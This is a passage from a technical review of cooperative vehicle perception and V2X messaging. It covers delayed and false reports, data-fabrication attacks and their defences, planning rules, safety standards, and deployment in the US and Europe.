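| Select2Drive, which predicts ahead to correct for delay | 46.9 | 45.1 | 43.8 |
| SiCP | 43.3 | 41.8 | 40.5 |
| Where2comm | 35.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 |

Select2Drive kept more than half of its advantage at a delay of 200 ms. Where2comm scored lower than the car without shared data even with no delay, so fresh data don't help if the planner uses them badly. The radio bandwidth also fell from 20 to 5 MHz as the delay rose, so the decline isn't due to delay alone.

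With a delay of 200 ms, sharing data still improved the overall score but hardly reduced collisions with other vehicles. Select2Drive's rate of these collisions was 0.27 with no delay, 0.31 at 100 ms and 0.37 at 200 ms, compared with 0.38 for the car without shared data. The individual rates are uncertain because the test covered only 31 routes, but they are a reason to report collisions separately in any test of delay.

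In *SwarmDrive*, the success rate of vehicles with language models also fell gradually as messages were lost, from 95.3% with no losses to 85.9% with 20% lost and 76.9% with 40% lost. Even with 40% lost, the vehicles did better than they did without messages. In a harder version of the test, success rose from 69.8% for one vehicle to 92.6% for four. Beyond four vehicles, competition for the radio channel began to outweigh the benefit of more information.

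Detection accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a drive with late messages will end in a driving violation. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* compared simulated drives that did and didn't. For late fusion, average precision was 0.38 in the drives with violations and 0.52 in the others. The gap was much smaller for F-Cooper, which shares feature maps, at 0.38 and 0.40.

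Delay does far more harm in the car's own control loop. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) added delay between a simulated car's sensors and its controls. With up to 100 ms of delay, the car completed more than 90% of its routes, but with 200 ms it completed fewer than 10%. In *SWIFT* (2026), a different system's driving score fell from 75.6 at 100 ms to 50.2 at 500 ms and 11.3 at one second.

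The car's steering and its response to everything around it were also late, so these figures aren't limits on how late a report alone can be. They do show why a planner shouldn't wait for reports. If it pauses for 100 ms to include a message about a car 400 m ahead, it also reacts 100 ms later to the car directly in front.

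## What happens when a report is false?

A report can be false because the sender made a mistake or because someone wants to mislead the receiver. ETSI's *Misbehaviour Reporting service* (2026), a European standard, classes both as misbehaviour, and a receiving car often can't tell them apart. Mistakes happen at any time and place, and many do no harm, but an attacker can choose the moment when a false report is most dangerous.

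### Honest mistakes

The simplest mistake is a wrong detection, which the sender passes on in its object list. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors in simulated drives with three to five connected cars. Most were more than 50 m from the car that produced them, and most were brief. A receiver can therefore filter out many of them by giving distant detections less weight and waiting for a second message. This doesn't help when the error has a lasting cause. If a detector mistakes a trailer on the hard shoulder for a car in the lane, it may repeat the mistake in every message until the sender has driven past.

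A hazard notice can also outlast its hazard, for example when a broken-down car drives off. ETSI suggests comparing the notice with the speed in that car's own position messages, since a speed above zero shows that the "stationary" vehicle has left. A receiver can also check whether other cars are passing the spot normally. The first check fails if a roadside unit sent the notice about a car without a radio, because that car doesn't transmit its speed. The second fails on an empty road.

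A faulty position or clock puts real objects in the wrong place, as in the earlier example, where a 2 m pose error created a ghost object. Software that tries to correct the pose can also move objects the wrong way. In one failure that Li and colleagues examined, most of the error came from a single wrongly matched pair of cars.

### Wrong timestamps inside one car

Timing faults can also spoil a car's detections before it shares them. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with access to a car's internal network who disturbs the timing of its camera and lidar data. They tested two detectors, MVXNet and BEVFusion, on recordings from real roads. The table gives the detectors' average precision in detecting cars.

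| Data one frame late | MVXNet | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | almost unchanged | about 82 |
| Lidar | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | about 10 | 9.6 |

These drops probably overstate how many cars the detectors missed. The lidar in the MVXNet test scanned ten times a second, so a car carrying it at 10 m/s moves 1 m between scans. Lidar data that is one scan late therefore puts even parked cars 1 m out of place, which is enough for a detected car to fail the 0.7 overlap rule commonly used for cars.

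Tracking depended more on the camera than on the other sensor. A three-frame camera delay reduced one tracker's accuracy by 73%. When both sensors were five frames late, accuracy fell by only 1.4% because their data still matched.

Shahriar and colleagues also fed old lidar data to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run the car missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already gone past. They did not test the attack on a real vehicle.

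One defence checks whether recent camera and lidar data match as well as they normally do. For a steady disturbance, it rated a disturbed sample as more suspicious than a normal one 97% to 99% of the time. For random disturbances, this fell to 88% to 92% because some of the data still lined up by chance.

### Needless braking and missed braking

A ghost object in the ego vehicle's lane can make it brake on an empty road. Suppose it brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes just as hard. That driver covers 45 m before starting to brake, so if the ego vehicle stops completely, any gap shorter than 45 m ends in a collision. If the ego vehicle releases the brakes after one second, a gap of about 9 m is enough.

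A false report can also make a real object disappear from the merged picture or appear outside the lane, so that the ego vehicle doesn't brake for it. If a sender leaves a hidden car out of its list, the ego vehicle has no less information than it would without a radio. The omission becomes dangerous if the planner treats the lane as clear because no car was reported. False data are even more dangerous if they can override the ego vehicle's own sensor data, which depends on how the software merges the two.

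### What a digital signature proves

Vehicles sign their messages digitally. Each sender has a private key and a certificate, issued by a recognised authority, that contains the matching public key. The sender's software computes a signature from the message and the private key, and the receiver checks it with the public key. If anyone changes the message on the way, the check fails.

A valid signature therefore shows that an authorised sender signed the message and that it arrived unaltered, but not that there is a car at the reported position. A signature check misses messages with a proper signature but flawed content, which *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) calls "spurious". It catches only messages with a flawed signature, which the survey calls "bogus".

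Attackers with valid keys are the main concern in this research. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, point out that these insiders look like any other participant. Someone who controls a vehicle can change its data before the software signs it. Secure hardware could confirm that the sender's software is running unmodified, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, consider the added delay too long for real-time use. Such hardware also wouldn't prevent unintentional detection errors.

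### Experiments with fabricated data

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic study of this threat. Its attacker fully controls one participating vehicle but cannot break the encryption or take over other vehicles. In simulated traffic, the attacker tried to make the victim detect a nonexistent car or miss a real one within 30 m. The table shows how often this worked.

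| Data shared | Car added | Car removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar data | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature maps | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Object lists | 98.7% | 0.3% |

A false report can easily add a nonexistent car to a merged object list, but it can almost never remove a real one, because the car stays in the list as long as one honest vehicle detects it. When vehicles share raw data or feature maps, a single detector processes the combined data, so false data from one sender can hide a car that others have measured. Object lists therefore have a safety advantage that detection scores don't show. The success rates for adding a car are somewhat inflated, since they count any detected box that overlaps the chosen place at all.

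The researchers also recorded data from three real cars on a test track and replayed it through Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one scene, Apollo stopped the car for a vehicle that didn't exist. In another, the attack hid a real vehicle until Apollo could no longer avoid it, and the software reported a collision.

The 2026 study by Zhang, Zhang and Mao examined a subtler change, in which false feature maps shifted the apparent positions of real cars by up to half a metre at a time. The ego vehicle's software tracks each car and predicts its path, so a small sideways shift repeated over several frames can look like the start of a lane change.

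In simulator tests of the effect on driving, the ego vehicle braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, losing on average about half its speed within a second. In a second set of ten runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and false data made it appear farther to the side. In four of these runs, the ego vehicle braked late, with less than 1.5 s left before impact, compared with 2.6 s normally.

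The effect was much weaker on recordings of real traffic, where the false data brought a car's predicted path within 3 m of the ego vehicle in 7% to 11% of scenes, compared with 19% to 50% in simulated data. The abstract's "up to 50%" refers to the simulated scenes.

### Checks against physics and the map

The simplest defence is to reject reports that can't be true. ETSI groups such checks by what the receiver compares a message with: the message's own values, the sender's earlier messages, the map and other local knowledge, the receiver's sensors, or other messages, including those from other senders. A hazard notice is suspicious if its timestamp is later than the receiver's clock, and so is an emergency-braking warning if the sender's latest position message showed the vehicle speeding up.

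*V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service* (2021) suggests checking whether each object in an object list lies inside the area that the sender's sensors cover. An object outside that area probably doesn't exist. The 2026 standard has reporting formats for position messages and hazard notices, but none specifically for object lists.

These checks catch crude errors, such as a car in a field, a speed of 400 km/h or a clock that runs well ahead, but they miss a slow clock. They would also miss a false report of a stopped car in a real lane within the sender's range, because cars do stop on roads. A detector error or a competent attacker will usually produce a plausible report.

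### Comparing free space

A lidar also detects empty space. If a beam reaches the road surface 40 m away, no car stands in its path. Zhang, Jin and colleagues used this in a defence called CAD (Collaborative Anomaly Detection). Each vehicle shares a map that marks areas as free, occupied or unknown, and the receiver projects the occupied areas forward to a common time. If the merged picture contains a car in an area that an honest vehicle marked free, the car may not exist. If the picture shows no object in an occupied area, something may have erased one.

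Each map takes only about 10 KB, and the whole check took 92 ms. The paper's abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false alarms, but the results for individual attacks on cars range from 81% to 84%. In the test-track scenes, CAD raised the alarm at least 1.5 s before a collision or hard braking. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 45 m in 1.5 s, which is less than the distance it needs to stop.

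CAD works poorly when the false position overlaps the true one. In tests by Zhang, Zhang and Mao on simulated data, it detected 47% to 73% of their full attack when a car's false position was 0.5 to 2 m from its true one, but under 5% when the distance was less than half a metre. CAD must ignore small conflicts because ordinary timing and position errors cause them all the time.

The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, compares the vehicles' feature maps only in the area around each object that matters to the planner. A small change is noticeable there but would be lost in an average over the whole map. PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% of the half-metre attacks in simulated data and about half of them in real recordings, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

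Both methods need another vehicle with useful data on the same place. CAD can't detect a false object in an area that no honest vehicle observes, because no honest vehicle can report that the space is free.

### Agreement among senders

A receiver can also check which senders agree with each other. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* describes ROBOSAC, which merges data from random groups of senders and compares each result with the receiver's own detections. It looks for a group whose result is consistent with those detections and leaves out the other senders.

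This method works badly against a single false object among many correct ones. When Liu and colleagues tested ROBOSAC with one to three false or missing objects, it rejected the attacker in only 2% to 6% of cases, about as often as it rejected honest senders. A stricter limit would also reject more honest senders. The method also conflicts with the purpose of sharing, because the most useful sender is often one that detects things the ego vehicle can't.

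Defences that trust the majority can blame an honest vehicle. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a physical object that some vehicles could detect and others couldn't, depending on their viewpoint. No vehicle sent false data, yet these defences flagged or suppressed the targeted honest vehicle in up to 88% of scenes.

The group then had each vehicle mark places where its own data were uncertain, so that the defence could ignore disagreements there. This cut the attack's success by 35% to 100%, depending on the setting. However, the defence may also miss a real attack in such a place. Similar disagreements can arise in ordinary traffic without an attack, for example when a low trailer is obvious from the side but hard to detect from behind.

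### Sender reputation

Software can keep a trust score for each sender instead of judging each message separately. Hallyburton and Pajic's system, MATE, estimates which objects each sender should be able to detect from its position and compares them with the objects the sender reports. Senders with low trust scores have less influence on the merged picture. In simulations, MATE identified compromised senders with nearly 90% accuracy and removed 94% of the error that the attacks caused.

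A single score per sender can hide an object that the sender repeatedly invents. Suppose a sender correctly reports 20 objects in each of ten successive messages, but also reports the same nonexistent object each time. It has made 200 correct reports and 10 false ones, so its score is 200/210, or about 95%. If the software keeps a separate score for each object, the invented one scores 0 out of 10.

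SABER, which Liu and colleagues developed, keeps a separate score of this kind for each suspicious object, and the lowest score limits the sender's overall trust. It judges an object using only the other senders' reports, so an attacker can't support its own claim. The table compares SABER with MATE when one sender falsified a single object in its list.

| Senders flagged | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|
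| Dishonest, hid a car | 97% | 90% |
| Dishonest, added a car | 11% | 100% |
| Honest, during these attacks | 10% to 15% | 3% to 6% |
| Honest, before any attack | 22% to 23% | 0.6% to 1.5% |

Even SABER's low false-alarm rate could be a problem if attacks are rare. If one sender in 1,000 were dishonest, SABER would flag 6 to 15 honest senders for every dishonest one, based on the false-alarm rates measured before an attack. With each false alarm, the ego vehicle might lose a useful view of the road.

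Reputation also takes time to build. The attacks in the table lasted ten frames, or about a second, and a car at 30 m/s travels 30 m in that time. SABER may miss an attack that lasts only one or two frames or keeps switching between objects. On a motorway, the ego vehicle may never have encountered the sender, and vehicles regularly change their broadcast identity, which makes it hard to carry over a score from an earlier encounter.

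A central authority can collect evidence over a longer period. Under the ETSI standard, a vehicle sends suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority, which can have the sender's certificate revoked. SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a US format for such reports. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) also lists software updates among the possible remedies, which would suit a faulty sender better than revoking its certificate. This process can protect drivers who meet the sender later. It doesn't run in real time, and a car may not upload its evidence until it next has a suitable connection, so it can't protect the driver who has just received the false report.

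### When only one sender can see the place

All the defences that compare observations need a second observation, but a report is most valuable when nobody else can see the place it describes. If one vehicle reports a stopped car behind a truck and no other connected vehicle can see that stretch of road, the receiver has nothing to compare the report with. Liu and colleagues note that even an honest report from another vehicle may not settle the matter, because the receiver then has two conflicting reports and cannot tell which is true.

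Zhang, Jin and colleagues considered this a minor gap because honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 m of the victim, but a car at 30 m/s travels that distance in one second. Zhang, Zhang and Mao similarly argue that false objects in blind spots are usually too far away to be dangerous, and give an example where the nearest was more than 20 m from the victim. This may be true in slow city traffic, but on a fast road a car has to respond to obstacles hundreds of metres ahead.

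The sender's own movements provide some evidence of whether its report is true. If it reports a stopped car in its lane and then drives straight through that position, its detector was probably wrong. This check helps detect honest mistakes, but an attacker can falsify the sender's position as well.

How much the ego vehicle should trust a single report depends on how rare the hazard is and how often senders raise false alarms. Suppose a hidden stretch of road contains a stopped car once in 10,000 passes. A sender reports the car 95% of the time when it is there, and falsely reports one on 1 in 10,000 passes when the road is clear. In a million passes, there would be about 95 true reports and 100 false ones, so a report would be true 49% of the time. If a second sender with the same error rates independently reported the same car, the probability that the car was there would rise to 99.99%.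 If the second sender had only passed on the first one's report, the probability would stay at 49%.

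## How can a car use reports without depending on them?

A car should drive better with good reports, and hardly worse than a car without a radio when reports are late, missing or false. Landle and colleagues sort their server's failures into three effects on the planner: a missing road user, an old position or a wrong predicted path. Ghost objects are a fourth effect. Designers can limit the damage from each effect even when the car can't tell what caused it.

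### Dropping old reports

The simplest rule is to ignore any report older than a fixed limit, such as the 300 ms that Landle and colleagues use in city traffic. This keeps the planner from acting on outdated positions of moving cars, but one limit can't suit every report. A report of a stopped car is still useful after 2 s, yet a 300 ms limit would make the planner ignore it. A better limit depends on how far the object could have moved and how much road the ego vehicle has left.

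An age limit also relies on the clocks agreeing. If the sender's clock is 200 ms fast, a report that is 400 ms old appears to be 200 ms old and passes. If the ages of reports fluctuate around the limit, a reported car can appear and vanish several times a second, and the planner may brake and release each time. Keeping the reported car on the map for a while, with growing uncertainty, avoids this.

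After dropping a report, the car has to drive on its own sensors. In the eCAV simulation platform, Landle and colleagues let each vehicle override the server's data with its own when the server's are too old. This works only if the car's own detection and tracking run all the time, because new tracks take time to form. Many cars may need the override at once, because the Conductor server sends the same result to every car at a junction.

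The car's own sensor data should override reports only where those sensors have a clear view. Its lidar can't detect a stopped car behind a truck, so if its own data replaced the shared map everywhere, the stopped car would disappear from it.

### Wider margins for unconfirmed objects

The planner can leave more room around an object instead of dropping an old report about it. *Edge-Assisted V2X Motion Planning and Power Control Under Channel Uncertainty* (2022) does this by converting communication delay into extra safe distance. In the earlier example, a car that braked hard could be 12 m behind its predicted position after 2 s. If it could also have accelerated at 2 m/s², it might be 4 m ahead, and the planner would have to leave room for both. But a wide enough margin extends into the next lane and makes the ego vehicle slow for a car that isn't in its way.

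A planner that works with probabilities can rate a plan as safer because a report is less precise. Suppose it calculates the chance that a reported car is within 10 m of the ego vehicle's planned position. If the estimate is centred on that position with a standard deviation of 5 m, the chance is 95%. With a standard deviation of 50 m, it is only 16%. A planner that accepts any plan below a set probability therefore also needs a limit based on the worst-case position of the reported car.

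A report can also prepare the car without changing its motion. Autotalks, a maker of V2X chips, suggests building up brake pressure and lowering the detection threshold where the reported vehicle should come into view. In its example, the onboard system then recognises the danger in 100 ms instead of 400 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m less. However, a false report makes the car more likely to brake for sensor noise at that spot.

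### A safety check that ignores reports

A planner can use reports more freely if a separate check, based only on onboard sensors, can override it. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes such a check. It assumes that a vehicle could emerge from the edge of any hidden area and computes where that vehicle could go. The self-driving car always keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in case one does. In the tests, a planner that ignored hidden areas had a collision, while the car using the check slowed down further when a passing vehicle blocked more of its view.

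*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planning method that prepares for the traffic the car expects but keeps full braking available from the next planning cycle, 0.2 s later. One test scenario is a hill crest, where the view gets shorter as the car approaches. If the crest cuts the view to 50 m, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after 0.2 s can stop for a stationary object only if it is driving at about 23 m/s or less.

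Reports can improve the plan a car expects to follow without changing the safety check. For example, a report of a stopped car beyond the crest of a hill lets the planner slow down early, so the car rarely needs its emergency braking.

The drawback is that the car must drive slowly wherever its view is poor. *Representing the Unknown* (2018) describes a simple everyday scene with an oncoming vehicle in which stopping is the only provably safe action, even if the oncoming vehicle accelerates less or the self-driving car has stronger brakes.

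### Reports that can only add caution

Under an asymmetric rule, a report may make the car more cautious than its own sensors require, but never less. For speed, this means

*v* = min(*v*₁, *v*₂)

where *v*₁ is the highest speed that the car's own sensors justify and *v*₂ is the highest speed that the reports advise. A false report of a clear road can't raise *v* above *v*₁. If a sender cancels a hazard notice, the speed can return to *v*₁ but no higher.

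Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal, in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, turned this rule into a design for motorway driving. A hazard report can only put the car into a "cautious state", in which it slows gently and avoids unnecessary lane changes. Emergency manoeuvres require detection by the car's own sensors. The group simulated a stationary hazard that the sensors detected from about 75 m, with ten runs for each condition:

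| Report | Speed at detection | Time to collision | Average braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 km/h | 3.1 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| Correct | 59.6 km/h | 4.5 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| Hazard 50 m closer than reported | 71.5 km/h | 3.7 s | 2.0 m/s² |

Even the inaccurate report helped. Hasan and colleagues also argue that when a report is missing or false, the car is at least as safe as one without reports, but they didn't simulate a false alarm. They reason that slowing gently creates no risk of a rear-end collision, which is too strong, because a car doing 60 km/h among traffic doing 90 is a hazard to an inattentive driver behind, however gently it slowed.

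The asymmetric rule also works only if *v*₁ is safe without any reports. If developers shorten the following gap because reports usually arrive, a missing report becomes dangerous again.

Reports must not influence *v*₁ either. In the attack tests on shared feature maps, false data from one sender could hide a real car from the merged picture. Calculating *v*₁ from that picture would break this rule, even if unintentionally. The car therefore needs a separate detector that uses only data from the car's own sensors, which takes extra computing power.

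Extra caution can also be harmful. The rule alone would let a car with traffic close behind it make an emergency stop for a ghost object. Hasan and colleagues prevent this by limiting how hard a report can make the car brake. Reports can still help under this limit. Suppose a true report arrives when the hidden car is only 120 m away, and the ego vehicle slows from 30 m/s at 2 m/s². By the time its lidar detects the hidden car at 80 m, the ego vehicle has slowed to 27 m/s, just slow enough to stop by braking at 6 m/s².

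A ghost object can also make a safe manoeuvre look unsafe. If a real obstacle appears and the only way out is the next lane, a false report of a car there could stop the ego vehicle from swerving. In an emergency, the car's own clear view of that lane should therefore overrule the report. Hasan and colleagues' cautious state suppresses early lane changes, but a report can be a reason to make one if the car's own sensors alone show enough free space to do it safely.

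The car also needs a rule for when to stop being cautious. In Hasan and colleagues' model, it returns to normal once the reported position is within range of its own sensors and they detect nothing. If a truck blocks the sensors' view, the car could stop being cautious while the stopped car ahead is still hidden. It should speed up only when its sensors have a clear view of the reported position, or when there is other evidence that the position is empty.

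### When a report could permit a manoeuvre

Under the asymmetric rule, a car loses one of the main benefits of reports. A car waiting to turn across hidden traffic can't go just because a roadside unit reports a gap. It has to creep forward until its own sensors can check the gap, which is slow and sometimes puts its nose in the path of traffic.

*Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (Müller, Strohbeck and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that used reports to decide when it could merge on a public road in Ulm, Germany. The car had to give way at a junction where a house hid the priority road. Roadside cameras and lidars covered about 85 m of that road, or 10 s of travel at the 30 km/h limit. A server sent the car a list of approaching vehicles and their predicted positions, and the car chose a gap before it could see the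 road.

The car keeps its own object list and the external one separate and compares them where both cover the same area. If they disagree significantly, it relies on its own list. It then calculates the risk of each possible merge as

risk = (1 − *r*) + *r* × *c*

where *r* is the estimated reliability of the external data and *c* is the probability of a conflict if the data are reliable. Suppose *r* is 0.98 and *c* is 0.01. The risk is then almost 3%, and doubts about the source account for two thirds of it. If the accepted limit were 1%, the car would have to wait even if the list showed an empty road.

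The car can brake and stop at the give-way line until it passes a point of no return. It has to slow to about 4 m/s for a bend anyway, and from that speed it can stop in 2 m at its braking limit of 4 m/s². It therefore passes that point late and at low speed, which makes this a mild test of relying on a report, and turning across fast traffic would be a much harder one.

The merges looked sensible, with the car slowing for traffic and taking gaps that opened when other drivers turned off. But Müller and colleagues' lane-keeping analysis covers 15 merges. Even if all of them were safe, the true failure rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

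Using reports to permit manoeuvres would require much more evidence. Suppose a car is approaching on one turn in ten, and the roadside sensor misses it once in 10,000 times. One turn in 100,000 would then begin on a false report of a clear road. To show with 95% confidence that the sensor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 cars, engineers would need about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss. On a road with 5,000 cars a day, a fixed sensor would record that many in six days. Engineers would need a second sensor to check the first, and much more time to cover fog, snow and low sun. A passing vehicle can't build up such a record for each place it reports on.

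A report that a road is clear also has to include the area the sensors observed. The part that can still be assumed clear shrinks as the report ages, because a car just outside the area may have driven in. At 25 m/s, a car can travel 50 m into the area in 2 s.

### The stopped car under four conditions

Suppose the ego vehicle follows the truck at 30 m/s, with the 90 m gap that lets it stop using only its own sensors. It responds to an unconfirmed report by decelerating at 1 m/s² to 25 m/s. The truck swerves out 20 m before the stopped car. The ego vehicle then sees the stopped car for the first time and takes half a second to react.

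| Report | Action | Distance at first view | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, received 400 m away | Slow to 25 m/s at once | 146 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 2 s old on arrival | Slow to 25 m/s, starting 60 m later, and allow for the car having moved | 136 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| None | Stay at 30 m/s and keep the 90 m gap | 110 m | 4.7 m/s² |
| False, with no car there | Slow to 25 m/s, then speed up once the truck has driven through the reported place | none | none |

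With a report, the ego vehicle gets its first view earlier because it has dropped farther behind the truck. The 2 s delay hardly matters, but a 300 ms age limit would have discarded the report and nearly doubled the braking needed.

The false alarm delays the ego vehicle by less than 2 s. A driver behind who slows in the same way 1.5 s later ends up 7.5 m closer, compared with 45 m if the ego vehicle had made an emergency stop. If the false report had instead described the lane as clear, the ego vehicle would have ignored it.

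When there is no report, how hard the ego vehicle must brake depends on the gap. With the 60 m gap from the earlier example, it would have to brake at 6.9 m/s² to avoid the stopped car.

### What the safety standards ask for

Three standards each cover part of the problem. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a memory error that corrupts an object list. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and judge how severe each would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether people could still avoid that harm. From this they assign one of four integrity levels, A to D, with D the strictest.

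ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. For example, a detector with no fault may still mistake a trailer on the hard shoulder for a car in the lane. UL 4600, from the safety-standards organisation UL (2023), covers the safety argument for vehicles that drive without human supervision, either singly or in a group such as a platoon. For a car that uses reports, that argument would have to include reasons why the car remains safe when the reports fail.

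ISO 26262 is hard to apply to data from another maker's vehicle. 5GAA's *Safety treatment in V2X applications* (2021) observes that the standard assumes the safety work stays within a single vehicle. A V2X system also includes the network, roadside sensors and parts of other vehicles, which different companies designed.

5GAA's *Safety Treatment in V2X Applications Phase 2* (2025) describes what the receiver would need to know about the sender, including the limits of its sensors, the conditions they were designed for, and what the sender uses the data for. A sensor for cruise control, for example, measures the speed of cars ahead well but may have blind spots that would be unacceptable for lane keeping.

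Senders can't easily supply all this. According to 5GAA, a full description could be orders of magnitude larger than the sensor data. It could also expose the sender's identity, reveal trade secrets, or make the sender liable for mistakes in it.

5GAA suggests sending the fixed details once and storing them, or defining standard classes so that a sender need only transmit a class number. Alternatively, the authority that approves a vehicle model could check its sensors and software and issue a certificate with a trust level. A car could then judge a report from an unfamiliar vehicle immediately, but manufacturers and regulators would have to agree on who runs the scheme. *S2V2X* proposes treating V2X as one more sensor in the car and assigning it safety targets.

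The asymmetric rule makes the task easier. 5GAA notes in its technical report *Safety Treatment in Connected and Automated Driving Functions phase 2* (2025) that the required integrity level depends on how a vehicle uses a function. A false report that can only cause gentle slowing is a milder hazard than one that can trigger an emergency stop or permit a turn, so its sender should have to meet a lower integrity requirement.

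### Statistical guarantees

If the sender's design is unknown, its past errors might provide evidence instead. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers have 999 reported positions for which they know the true position. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and find that the 950th is 3 m. The next error will then be 3 m or less with a probability of at least 95%, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

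*Safe Navigation in Dynamic Environments Using Data-Driven Koopman Operators and Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the method relies on the data being exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no statistical difference. A new detector, the first fog of autumn or an attacker who chooses when to lie would break this assumption. A limit on position errors also doesn't cover cars that the sender failed to report. A limit that holds 95% of the time is a low standard for driving, but calculating a useful limit that fails only once in a million times would require about a million past errors.

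Recent work tries to make such limits more useful for a single system's own perception. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the error limit vary with the system's state, then calculates where the system could end up given those errors. *Beyond Confidence* (2025) adds the option not to answer when uncertainty is high. A planner could similarly mark a place as unknown when a report about it is doubtful.

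Another approach, integrity monitoring, comes from satellite navigation. *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) traces it to a 1980s method for checking how far a receiver can trust GPS signals. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals agree. The review notes that mixed traffic and differences in vehicles' sensors and computers make this hard in cooperative driving. Integrity monitoring also can't help with a hidden car that only one vehicle has detected, because there is no second report to compare.

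Which errors are measured also matters. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) evaluates cooperative perception from the ego vehicle's position and focuses on dangerous mistakes, such as placing a nearby obstacle too far away or drawing a box that leaves out part of the side facing the ego vehicle. An ordinary overlap score is the same for a box 1 m too far away as for one 1 m too close, but only the first leaves the car with less room to stop than the planner calculated.

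## Do vehicles on the road use such reports today, and has it helped?

Cars in Europe and China already exchange reports by direct radio, and phone apps pass hazard warnings to many more drivers over mobile networks. Nearly all of these reports go to human drivers. Driverless fleets seem to rely mainly on their own sensors and what their own vehicles share. Field evidence so far comes mostly from human drivers, traffic lights and detection tests, and we can learn little from it about crashes involving self-driving cars.

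### The United States: rules for the radio, none for the car

For years US carmakers could choose between two kinds of direct radio. DSRC is related to Wi-Fi, while cellular V2X (C-V2X) comes from mobile-phone technology but can link vehicles without a network. In 2020 the FCC chose C-V2X and opened the lower 45 MHz of the vehicle band to unlicensed devices, which left 5.895 to 5.925 GHz for road safety. The FCC (2024) then wrote the technical rules, including which messages get priority. According to the FCC (2025), new licences since February 11, 2025 cover only C-V2X roadside units, and the older DSRC units must stop operating on December 14, 2026. C-V2X radios can't decode DSRC signals, so road agencies that installed DSRC have to replace it.

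No rule requires a car to have either radio. In January 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, proposed requiring one in every new light vehicle. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the agency dropped the idea during the Trump administration, but the formal withdrawal appeared in the Federal Register (2023) in November 2023. NHTSA still thought the technology had "tremendous promise", but it had based all its technical requirements on DSRC, and the radio standard and the band had both since changed.

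Without a mandate, few US carmakers fitted radios. According to Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X*, the number of equipped vehicles built in North America dropped considerably in 2020 because one model, the Cadillac CTS, had gone out of production.

The government now relies on targets and grants. U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024) is a national plan with these goals, none of them binding:

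| Goal | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of traffic-light junctions with V2X in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| Vehicles with direct radio | 2 carmakers building or committed | 5 models | 20 models |

The vehicle goals are much weaker than the road goals. Twenty models could account for a small share of new cars, so the country could meet every target in the table and still have few vehicles that send reports.

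Progress since then has been mainly at the roadside. A $60 million federal programme pays for sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. RCR Wireless News' *DoT releases national V2X plan* lists 750 physical and virtual roadside units and about 400 fleet vehicles for the Arizona project. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) describes readiness demonstrations in Texas in July 2026 and Utah in August, with Arizona's planned for later in the year. The demonstrations included vehicles with factory-fitted radios and covered warnings about red-light violations and pedestrians, as well as green lights for emergency vehicles. Michigan has a working system on two roads that combines direct radio with mobile-network links, according to the department's *ITS JPO at 2026 ITS America Conference & Expo* (2026).

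Congress hasn't revived the mandate. ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) covers three House bills and lists no requirement for V2X radios. The bills would let states spend more federal money on digital infrastructure and driver alerts, set up a safety framework for driverless trucks, and require automatic braking for bicycles and motorcycles. One would also bar federal money for lidars from certain foreign countries, which could make roadside units with sensors more expensive. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in late July that the main bill had not advanced since a committee approved it on May 22.

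### Europe: cars that already send messages

Volkswagen made direct radio standard in Europe on the eighth-generation Golf, launched in late 2019, and later on several electric models. These cars warn their drivers about nearby hazards such as a broken-down vehicle or the tail of a traffic jam. Volvo sends similar warnings through the mobile network. When one of its connected cars turns on its hazard lights, other Volvos approaching it can alert their drivers.

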